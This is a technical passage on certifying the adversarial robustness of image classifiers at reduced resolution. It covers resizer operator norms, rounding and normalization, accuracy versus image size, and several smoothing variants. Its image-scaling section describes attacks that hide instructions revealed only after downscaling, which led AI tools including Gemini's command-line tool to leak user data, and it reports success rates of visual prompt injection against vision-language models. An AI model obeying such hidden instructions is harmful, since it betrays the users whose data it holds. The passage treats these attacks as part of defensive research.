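In ℓ∞, ‖A‖ is the largest sum of the absolute weights that produce any one output value. For k × k average pooling, each output has k² weights of 1/k², so the norm is 1. In ℓ2, ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The pooling blocks don't overlap, so this is the Euclidean length of one block's weights, √(k² × 1/k⁴) = 1/k. Average pooling therefore leaves an ℓ∞ radius unchanged and multiplies an ℓ2 radius by k.

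Going from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 reduces each side by a factor of k = 7. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on the small image becomes 252/255, or about 0.99, on the large one. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 stays at 1/255. Cohen and colleagues also found, for smoothing, that pooling increased the ℓ2 radius by the same factor.

No resizer that preserves the brightness of a flat image can do better in either norm. Raising every value of the large image by the same amount raises every value of the small image by that amount too, so the ℓ∞ norm of A is at least 1. The small image has k² times fewer values, so the same perturbation becomes k times shorter in ℓ2, and the ℓ2 norm of A is at least 1/k. Shrinking an image can make the network's task easier to certify, but it cannot increase the ℓ∞ radius when the certificate is carried back to the large image.

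Copying each pixel's change in a small-image perturbation to every pixel of the matching block gives a full-size perturbation that average pooling maps back exactly to the small one. The full-size perturbation has k times the ℓ2 length and the same ℓ∞ size. So if r is the true robust radius of g, the converted radius is the true robust radius of f, except where the copied changes would leave the pixel range.

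### Other resizers

Keeping every k-th pixel in each direction leaves the certified ℓ2 radius at 36/255. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels passes the whole perturbation to the network, so the downsampling step has an operator norm of 1.

Bilinear resizing weights nearby pixels by their distance from the new pixel's position. Bicubic resizing uses a smooth curve that dips below zero, so some weights are negative. The antialiased versions widen the curve in proportion to the shrink factor, which lets more original pixels contribute. The norms below are calculated for halving an image. The bicubic rows use a = −0.5, a common setting for the parameter that controls how deep the dip is.

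| Resizer, halving each side | Weights in one direction | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ radius times | ℓ2 radius times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 average | (1, 1)/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Bilinear, antialiased | (1, 3, 3, 1)/8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Bicubic, fixed width | (−1, 9, 9, −1)/16 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Bicubic, antialiased | (−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3)/256 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2 |

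These resizers work along rows and columns separately, so each norm is the square of its value in one direction. For antialiased bicubic, the absolute weights in one direction sum to 304/256, or 1.1875, and squaring this gives 1.41. An ℓ∞ attacker reaches that figure by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Libraries adjust the weights near the image's edges, so these norms apply only away from the edges, and a certifier should compute the norm of the matrix in use.

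Negative weights matter most at the smallest perturbation budgets. After antialiased bicubic halving, a certificate for 1/255 covers only 0.71 grey levels on the original, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. At k = 7, the ℓ∞ norm is 1.35 and the certificate covers 0.74 grey levels. Both figures are somewhat pessimistic, because neighbouring outputs share pixels and cannot all reach their worst case at once. Certifying the resizer and network together may recover part of the loss.

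Area scaling extends average pooling to non-integer ratios by weighting each pixel by the fraction of it that lies inside the block. Its ℓ∞ norm is still 1, and its ℓ2 norm is exactly the inverse of the ratio. Reducing a 500 × 500 photograph to 224 × 224 this way multiplies the ℓ2 radius by 2.23.

Libraries can use different weights for a downsampling method of the same name. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, read the source code of three imaging libraries. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed widths of two pixels for bilinear and four for bicubic, whatever the shrink factor, while Pillow widened both as the factor grew. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect copy single pixels when the factor is an odd whole number. Reducing 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 with their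 bilinear method therefore uses only one pixel in 49, and the ℓ2 radius stays at 36/255. Averaging each 7 × 7 block would raise it to 252/255.

### Rounding, cropping and normalization

The rule requires a linear resizer, but image libraries often round the result to whole grey levels. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out that the resizers they studied store their weights as integers, so everything before the rounding is exactly linear.

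Rounding does not weaken an ℓ∞ certificate carried through average pooling. If two values differ by at most one grey level before rounding, they differ by at most one afterwards, as long as ties always round the same way, so a guarantee of 1/255 still holds. (Averages of 7 × 7 blocks of whole grey levels never tie, since 49 is odd.) With antialiased bicubic halving, however, a one-level attack can move a value by up to 1.41 levels before rounding and two afterwards, so the small image needs a certificate for 2/255.

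In ℓ2, rounding can undo the whole gain from pooling. Suppose every 7 × 7 average lies 24/49 of a level above a whole number, just under halfway. Raising one value in each block by one level lifts each average to 25/49, and all 3,072 averages round up. This changes the large image by an ℓ2 distance of about 55/255, well inside the radius of 252/255 that pooling seemed to give. But the small image also changes by about 55/255, which is outside its certified radius of 36/255. Few photographs have many averages so close to a threshold, but the proof has to hold for those that do. In the worst case, stored 8-bit images keep only the original radius of 36/255. The simplest remedy is to pass unrounded averages to the network.

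Clipping values to the permitted range never enlarges the difference between two images in either norm, so it is harmless. A fixed crop is also harmless, because it has norm 1 and changes outside the crop have no effect. A crop whose position depends on the image's content is different, because a small perturbation might move it, which would change A.

*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes pipelines that resize every image to one fixed size from dynamic ones, which choose the resolution from the size of the submitted image. In dynamic pipelines, the rule still applies to an attacker who alters pixel values at a given image size, but an attacker who can choose the size can also choose how the image is resized. Other systems use several reduced copies at once, so the perturbation reaches the model through each copy. One model that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested receives nine tiles at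 half size and a thumbnail at one-sixth. If averaging produced all of these, the ℓ2 norm of the combined resizing operation would be √(1/4 + 1/36), or 0.53, and the radius would grow 1.9-fold instead of doubling.

Normalization subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. The subtraction cancels when two images are compared, but the division enlarges perturbations. Common divisors for ImageNet are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the norm of this step is 1/0.224, or about 4.5. A radius of 1 in normalized units therefore guarantees only 0.224 on the scale from 0 to 1. Confusing the two scales would overstate the certificate by a factor of about 4.5, which is more than doubling the resolution could add.

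### Image-scaling attacks

A resizer that skips pixels gives an attacker a much easier option than making small changes to every pixel. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced image-scaling attacks, which change selected pixels so that an image turns into a different one when software shrinks it. In one example, a person sees a sheep in a 672 × 224 image, but the 224 × 224 version the network receives shows a wolf. They found that nearly all the default resizers in three popular deep learning frameworks were vulnerable, and the attack also worked on cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

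The attacker looks for the smallest ℓ2 change to the large image that makes its shrunken version match a chosen target. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the network. Even a perfectly robust classifier would fail, because it receives a picture of the target, such as a wolf.

Quiring and colleagues traced the attacks to the number of pixels a resizer reads. If it reads a window w pixels wide for each output pixel and shrinks each side by a factor of k, at most w²/k² of the image's pixels affect the result. At a tenfold reduction, this is 1% for copying single pixels and 4% for a fixed bilinear window. An attacker can leave the other pixels unchanged, so a person sees mostly the original image.

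The operator norm gives a rough estimate of the difference this makes. Suppose two unrelated 32 × 32 pictures have pixel values with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. The ℓ2 distance between them is then about 20. If the resizer keeps every seventh pixel, turning one into the other requires a perturbation of about 20 on the 224 × 224 image. With 7 × 7 averaging, it requires one seven times as large, or about 137. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity between images, is 26 decibels in the first case and 9 in the second. Quiring and colleagues treat values above 25 as a strong match and count an attack as a failure if the value is below 15.

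Their measurements fit this estimate. When they attacked area scaling by spreading the changes over each block, the shrunken image was classified as the target every time, but the average similarity was only 8.6 decibels and the target was visible in every attacked image. Choosing source images that already resembled the target raised the average to 16 decibels, but the target was still visible. Participants in a 36-person study missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the shrink factor exceeded 5, but always spotted attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. Averaging therefore protects by making the attack easy to notice, which doesn't stop an attacker who has no need to hide it.

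The attacks do not contradict the certificates, because both 20 and 137 are far beyond the ℓ2 radii of around 1 that current methods certify on many large images, and the attack changes individual pixels by much more than 8 grey levels. The attacks show that an ℓp budget is a poor guide to what people notice, since a person can overlook a sparse change many times larger than any certified one.

A defence can also replace the pixels that the resizer reads. Quiring and colleagues replace each one with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding others that the resizer reads. This stopped every standard attack they tried and restored the original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases. A median is not linear, but it cannot change by more than the largest change to its inputs, so an ℓ∞ certificate would keep its radius through this filter. Antialiasing is simpler, and *Downscaling Attack and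 Defense* (2020) notes that an attack would then require extensive changes to the source image. Quiring, Müller and Rieck also detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole image, but their best detector, which looks for regular peaks in the frequency spectrum, failed against attackers who knew about it.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes images with hidden instructions that appeared only after downscaling and led Google's Gemini command-line tool and other products to leak user data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested instructions that could not be recovered at 512 × 512 but became readable after heavy downsampling (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026). Their attacks succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four closed-source models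 that accept images and text.

Cakiroglu and colleagues reversed the attack by changing the original image in ways that the resizer removes completely, so that the network's input stays the same. Such changes always exist, because a smaller image has fewer values than the original. Under 2 × 2 averaging, one can raise a pixel and lower its neighbour in the same block by the same amount. Antialiased bicubic halving removes any multiple of the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 added along a row. They used such changes to add a third mark to a picture with two, and the model received identical data for both pictures. This attack also works on area scaling, which resists the original attack.

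A certificate on the original image extends without limit in these directions, which is not always desirable. If the question is how many marks there are, f gives the same answer for both pictures and must be wrong about one of them. However, legible examples were hard to make from real images. Cakiroglu and colleagues obtained 48 such pairs from 200 benchmark images, and only 8 had clearly legible marks.

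### Two threat models

An attacker who uploads an image to a service alters it before the service resizes it. The resizing is therefore part of the classifier, and the relevant guarantee is r/‖A‖ at the original size. Image-scaling attacks belong to this threat model.

In many experiments, the attacker instead alters an image that has already been shrunk. For ImageNet, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) resizes or crops the image, applies the attack, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, and then normalizes it. A certificate under this threat model guarantees r on the network's input but does not directly cover the photograph it came from. The certified results on 64 × 64 ImageNet likewise apply to the 64 × 64 files. This threat model is sensible for comparing networks, and it also fits a camera whose output is already the right size.

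The same 32 × 32 network, certified for 36/255 in ℓ2 or for 1/255 in ℓ∞, supports quite different statements depending on where the attacker acts:

| What the attacker alters | Resizing | ℓ2 guarantee | ℓ∞ guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 image | None after the attack | 36/255 | 1/255 |
| 224 × 224 image | 7 × 7 averages | 252/255 | 1/255 |
| 224 × 224 image | Every seventh pixel | 36/255 | 1/255 |
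| 224 × 224 image | Antialiased bicubic | 252/255 | 0.74/255 |

The last three rows assume that the network receives unrounded values. A reader who knows that the network was certified at 36/255, but not which resizing method was used, cannot tell whether the guarantee on the original image is 0.14 or 0.99.

A paper therefore has to state the image size at which the attacker acts and whether the radius is in pixel or normalized units. If it claims a guarantee for the original image, it also needs to give the resizing method, the library and its version, the antialiasing setting, and any rounding before the network. Naming the method as "bilinear" is not enough, because OpenCV and Pillow can produce different results with it.

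Photographs in collections such as ImageNet come in many sizes, so a single certified accuracy at the network's input size combines different guarantees on the originals. With area scaling, an ℓ2 radius of 1 on the 224 × 224 input becomes 2 for a 448 × 448 original and 4 for an 896 × 896 one. To report certified accuracy at a fixed ℓ2 budget on the originals, a researcher has to compute ‖A‖ for each image size and check whether each photograph's converted radius meets that budget.

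## What is gained and lost by certifying at lower resolution

An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 certificate for a small image can carry over to the original photograph, but it's only useful if the small image still shows enough to classify it correctly. ImageNet is a good dataset for measuring the loss in accuracy because researchers have trained networks on all 1,000 of its classes at several image sizes. At each size, a network's certified accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy.

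### ImageNet at 16, 32, 64 and 224 pixels

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank every ImageNet photograph to 64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 pixels and trained wide residual networks at each size. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained newer designs at 64 × 64. The figures for 224 × 224 come from *FViT* (2024), which introduces a vision transformer and lists older networks for comparison.

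| Pixels per side | Network | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Wide ResNet, 8.9 million parameters | 40.1% |
| 32 | Wide ResNet, 9.5 million parameters | 54.6% |
| 32 | Wide ResNet, 37.1 million parameters | 59.0% |
| 64 | Wide ResNet, 37.6 million parameters | 67.7% |
| 64 | ResNet-18 | 52.0% |
| 64 | EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% |
| 224 | ResNet-18 | 69.8% |
| 224 | FViT-Small | 82.3% |

Among networks with similar numbers of parameters, going from 16 to 32 pixels adds about 15 points, and going from 32 to 64 adds about 9. The step from 64 to 224 is harder to measure because the training recipes differ. ResNet-18 gains 18 points, but it shrinks a 64 × 64 image to a 2 × 2 grid of features before classifying it, while the wide networks keep an 8 × 8 grid. The gap between the best networks in the table at 64 and 224 pixels is about 15 points, and some of that probably reflects seven years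 of better design.

The choice of resizer hardly matters for accuracy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six methods from the Pillow library and found that five performed very similarly, while copying single pixels was worst at every learning rate they tried. They used Pillow's box filter, which averages pixels, for the rest of their experiments. Averaging is also the best resizer for converting a certificate at lower resolution into one for the original image, so accuracy and certification don't require different resizers.

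Accuracy varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. At 32 × 32, one of the wide networks had the right label among its top five guesses for every trolleybus, but for only 26% of plastic bags. Plastic bags may be hard to classify at any size, so resolution may not explain the whole difference.

Large pretrained networks seem to lose less accuracy at low resolution. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten image-and-text models on 15 datasets, including ImageNet. These models choose the label whose text best matches the image, without training on the dataset. The researchers shrank each image, then enlarged it to the size the model expects. Accuracy began to fall only below 64 × 64. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues say that networks trained at high resolution classify 64 × 64 images poorly. The enlargement step in *LR0.FM* probably explains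 much of the disagreement.

Randomized smoothing can use the same technique. It adds noise to the small image, and the base classifier enlarges each noisy copy before classifying it. This enlargement doesn't affect the certified radius. A Lipschitz network gains nothing this way, because enlarging an image by copying pixels increases the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation by the same factor that averaging reduces it.

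### Certified accuracy at 64 × 64 and at full size

For ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet, current methods fall far below the ceiling set by resolution. At 64 × 64 and a budget of 1/255, De Palma's certified accuracy is 14.12%, while the ceiling for ordinary networks is at least 67.7%. Most of the loss has causes other than resolution. A seven-layer network trained only against attacks has 40.3% ordinary accuracy at this size. Certified training with the same architecture lowers that to 28.6%, about half of which can be certified.

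De Palma's comparison with earlier methods on the same dataset and budget shows where the progress has come from:

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% | 38% |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% | 54% |
| SABR | 20.33% | 12.39% | 61% |
| Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% | 59% |
| De Palma's method | 28.62% | 14.12% | 49% |

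CROWN-IBP adds linear relaxation bounds to interval training, and Exp-IBP is one of the losses that combine attacks with interval bounds. Up to SABR, networks became both more accurate and easier to certify. Since then, certified accuracy has risen only because networks classify more images correctly, while the verifier can certify a smaller share of those images. Ordinary accuracy at 64 × 64 is therefore worth improving even though results are still far below the ceiling.

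Converting the 2019 smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues gives an ℓ∞ figure for full-size images. They certified 29% of 224 × 224 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99 grey levels, just short of 1/255. De Palma's radius of 1/255 on the small image would also hold on the full-size image if the small one was produced by averaging, so the two radii are almost the same. At that radius, the share of images certified at full size is twice De Palma's.

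That is mainly a comparison between methods, since Cohen and colleagues used a much larger network and their certificates are probabilistic. But it does show that an ℓ∞ guarantee of about one grey level is possible on ImageNet without shrinking the image.

Noise can also reduce accuracy as much as shrinking the image does. The smoothed full-size classifier with σ = 0.5 had 57% ordinary accuracy, slightly less than the 59.0% of the wide network on clean 32 × 32 images. Averaging the noisy image down to 32 × 32 would leave noise of about 18 grey levels per value. The 32 × 32 network would lose some accuracy to that noise, so these figures don't establish which design would certify more images.

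### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues' Dual Randomized Smoothing reduces the dimension without discarding any pixels. It splits the pixels of every 2 × 2 block between two sub-images according to a fixed pattern. Each sub-image gets its own Gaussian noise of level σ and its own base classifier. The method adds the two classifiers' probabilities for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

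Let p and q be the probabilities that the two base classifiers give to the winning class. The certified ℓ2 radius on the full image is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

The proof applies the ordinary smoothing certificate to each half. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the sum of the two probabilities to 1, which requires perturbations of the halves whose lengths add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)). Because the halves share no pixels, the squared length of the whole perturbation is the sum of the two squared lengths. For a given sum of lengths, the whole perturbation is shortest when the two lengths are equal, and it is then 1/√2 times their sum. The proof needs no conversion through a resizer, because every pixel of the original belongs to exactly one half.

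If p and q are both 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 1.64, compared with 1.16 for plain smoothing at the same probability. But each base classifier gets only half the pixels, so it has fewer over which to average out the noise, and its probability will usually be lower. For a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over the image, the two effects cancel exactly, because each half has half of the score but the noise in that score falls only by a factor of √2. If each half reaches 0.99, plain smoothing of the whole image would reach 0.9995, and its radius would also be 1.64.

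The method can still help in practice. With 100,000 noisy copies of each half, it can certify a radius of up to about 5.4σ, compared with 3.8σ for plain smoothing. A user can therefore reach a given radius with less noise. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in ordinary accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including when they combine their method with existing ways of training smoothed classifiers.

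The argument is weaker for their claim that the upper limit on the radius falls more slowly with d than it does for plain smoothing. It relies on the bound of Wu and colleagues, which stays near 5σ at every image size if σ is fixed. Applying the same bound to two equal halves gives about 7.1σ. The limit is higher by a constant factor of √2, but it does not fall with d in either case.

Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a plot in which both limits fall, but only because they set σ = 1/√d, which makes the noise 4.6 grey levels at 32 × 32 and 0.66 at 224 × 224. Even in this plot, the two curves fall at the same rate.

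### Projecting before smoothing

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reduces the dimension by keeping only the directions in which real images vary. Its classifier projects an image onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data, adds noise to the projected coordinates, and classifies the result. Average pooling is a simple case of such a projection, mapping each image to one that is constant within each block.

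The projection removes any perturbation perpendicular to the subspace. In the original space, the certified region therefore extends to the limits of the pixel range in perpendicular directions, but only to the smoothing radius in directions inside the subspace. A certified radius would describe only the shortest of these distances, so Pfrommer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the region's volume instead. They report volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods.

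Volume is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker chooses the direction. In 3,072 dimensions, raising a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10¹³. Volume can therefore grow enormously while the radius grows very little or not at all. If a projection preserves lengths within the subspace, projecting a noisy image gives the same distribution as projecting the image and then adding noise of the same level. Plain smoothing of a classifier that starts with this projection would therefore give the same ℓ2 radius as smoothing after the projection.

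The perpendicular directions matter for real networks, however. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Pfrommer and colleagues found that classifiers without the projection were vulnerable to perturbations perpendicular to the data, and that the regions certified with the projection covered these perturbations. The projection blocks perpendicular perturbations completely, but an attacker can still perturb the image within the subspace.

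How much is lost depends on what the subspace leaves out. If two classes differ only by a faint pattern that few training images contain, a low-dimensional approximation may drop that pattern, just as pooling drops fine texture.

### Averaging within groups of pixels

Square blocks blur the edges of objects. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) replaces the blocks with superpixels, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The method adds Gaussian noise to the full image, groups the pixels, and gives every pixel the average value of its group before classification. The ImageNet experiments used 1,000 groups of about 50 pixels each, so the classifier receives roughly as many separate colours as a 32 × 32 image has, but with outlines that follow the objects.

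If the pixel groups are the same for every image, averaging is a fixed first step of the base classifier, and the certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies without change. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, about 7 in the ImageNet setting. If the object is still recognisable after averaging, this raises the probability of the top class, and the certified radius grows with that probability.

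Goli and Farnia state that their guarantee for fixed groups holds when the ℓ2 length of the averaged perturbation is below the usual radius. This is correct if the averaged perturbation is a full-size image in which each pixel has its group's mean change. But their matrix has one column per group, which suggests a shorter vector with one mean per group. Under that reading, the guaranteed radius would be too large by a factor of √n.

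Superpixels depend on the image, so an attacker who alters a few pixels can move the boundaries between groups and change the averages in ways that no fixed matrix describes. Goli and Farnia's second theorem covers this case. It requires the averaging matrix to change by at most ρ times the distance between any two images, and it multiplies the radius by 1 − ρ.

No grouping that depends on the image can meet this condition, because there are only finitely many ways to divide the pixels into groups. Along a straight line between two images with different groups, the matrix must therefore jump at some point. The condition still fails if the claim covers only stored 8-bit images, because some one-level change to one value must move a pixel from one group to another. With groups of 50, this makes ρ at least about 7, so the factor 1 − ρ is negative.

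The software can avoid this problem simply by finding the superpixels separately in each noisy copy, as the paper's description of the method already suggests. The grouping is then part of the base classifier. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues allows any base classifier, including one that regroups pixels every time, so the ordinary radius holds with no condition on how the groups change. This argument would fail if the software found the groups once, on the clean image, because the attacker could then change the classifier itself.

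Grouping noisy pixels is less effective, though, because an algorithm that looks for similar colours tends to group pixels with similar noise, which then cancels less well. The reduction by √n holds only for groups chosen independently of the noise.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, superpixels gave higher certified accuracy than plain smoothing at the same noise level and radius, and the advantage grew with the noise until accuracy collapsed. The number of superpixels needed tuning for each dataset, because too many turn the method into plain smoothing and too few lose the image's details.

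The size of the advantage is uncertain. Goli and Farnia used standard pretrained ResNet-18 networks, and if these were trained only on clean images, plain smoothing was at a disadvantage. Training on noisy images might have provided part of the benefit of averaging. Ten classes are also much easier to tell apart after averaging than a thousand.

### Is a certificate for a smaller image legitimate?

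One argument for certifying small images is that "full-size" ImageNet results already come from resized photographs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe scaling and cropping the photographs to 224 × 224 as the usual first step, and the proofs do not require that size. With a suitable resizer, the certificate also covers changes an attacker makes to the original image before it is resized.

Defenders of certifying at lower resolution can add that any loss of information already lowers certified accuracy, because an object that becomes unrecognisable when the image is shrunk counts as a failure. This argument is good if the comparison includes classifiers that use the original resolution. De Palma's certified accuracy is about half the same network's ordinary accuracy, but only about a sixth of the 82.3% that FViT-Small reaches on full-size images.

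Certified accuracy on a test set can also understate a serious loss, because it weights each kind of image by how often it appears. A road sign 28 pixels wide in an image 896 pixels wide is 2 pixels wide after the image is shrunk to a width of 64. If one test image in a hundred depends on such a sign, a classifier that gets all of those images wrong loses only one percentage point of certified accuracy, even though those images may matter more to a driver than the rest.

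Medical images provide a direct measurement. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025) includes results on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images, at three sizes:

| Network | 28 × 28 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 79.62% | 84.26% | 86.80% |
| DenseNet-121 | 76.11% | 81.86% | 85.60% |

More than a third of the errors at 28 × 28 disappear at 128 × 128, and accuracy is still rising at the largest size. A hospital that certified VGG16 at 28 × 28 would lose seven points of accuracy to the lower resolution, before any loss from certification itself. The resolution loss is smaller than on ImageNet, where going from 64 to 16 pixels lowers accuracy by 28 points, though ImageNet also has far more classes to confuse.

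Some of the drop in these figures may come from the lesion's small size in the frame rather than from missing detail. The researchers placed each image in a black frame to fill the networks' 224 × 224 input, so a 28 × 28 lesion image occupied less than 2% of it. The dataset also consists of close-up images, and shrinking would do much more damage to a small lesion in a wide photograph.

Whether an error matters also depends on the task. Pathak and colleagues found that low-resolution mistakes on ImageNet were often reasonable, such as confusing vultures with bald eagles or bubbles with balloons. These confusions do little harm in a photo library, but a system that screens for malignant lesions is meant to avoid confusing them with harmless ones that look similar.

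Low resolution is more natural when the input is already small. Pathak and colleagues mention surveillance footage and satellite images, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention classifying a small part of a high-resolution image. In that last case, a certifier could work on the patch at its original resolution and lose no detail, but the patch's position would have to be fixed in advance or covered by the certificate.

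The remaining complaint is that people can read too much into low-resolution scores. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* takes its result on TinyImageNet as a sign that the method "scales favourably beyond the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings". That is a fair description of a step from 32 to 64 pixels and from 10 classes to 200, but the result is not evidence about 224 × 224 images or 1,000 classes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggested that findings on shrunken ImageNet may transfer to full-size images, but their evidence concerned learning rates and network widths, not robustness.

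A certified score at 64 × 64 is also weak evidence of whether the same training and verification would work on a network with the full 224 × 224 input. De Palma estimates that verifying the 50,000 test images at 64 × 64 takes about 1.2 million seconds, or two weeks, on one graphics card. At 224 × 224, the same convolutional layers would compute about 12 times as many activations, and the search for a proof could grow by an even larger factor.
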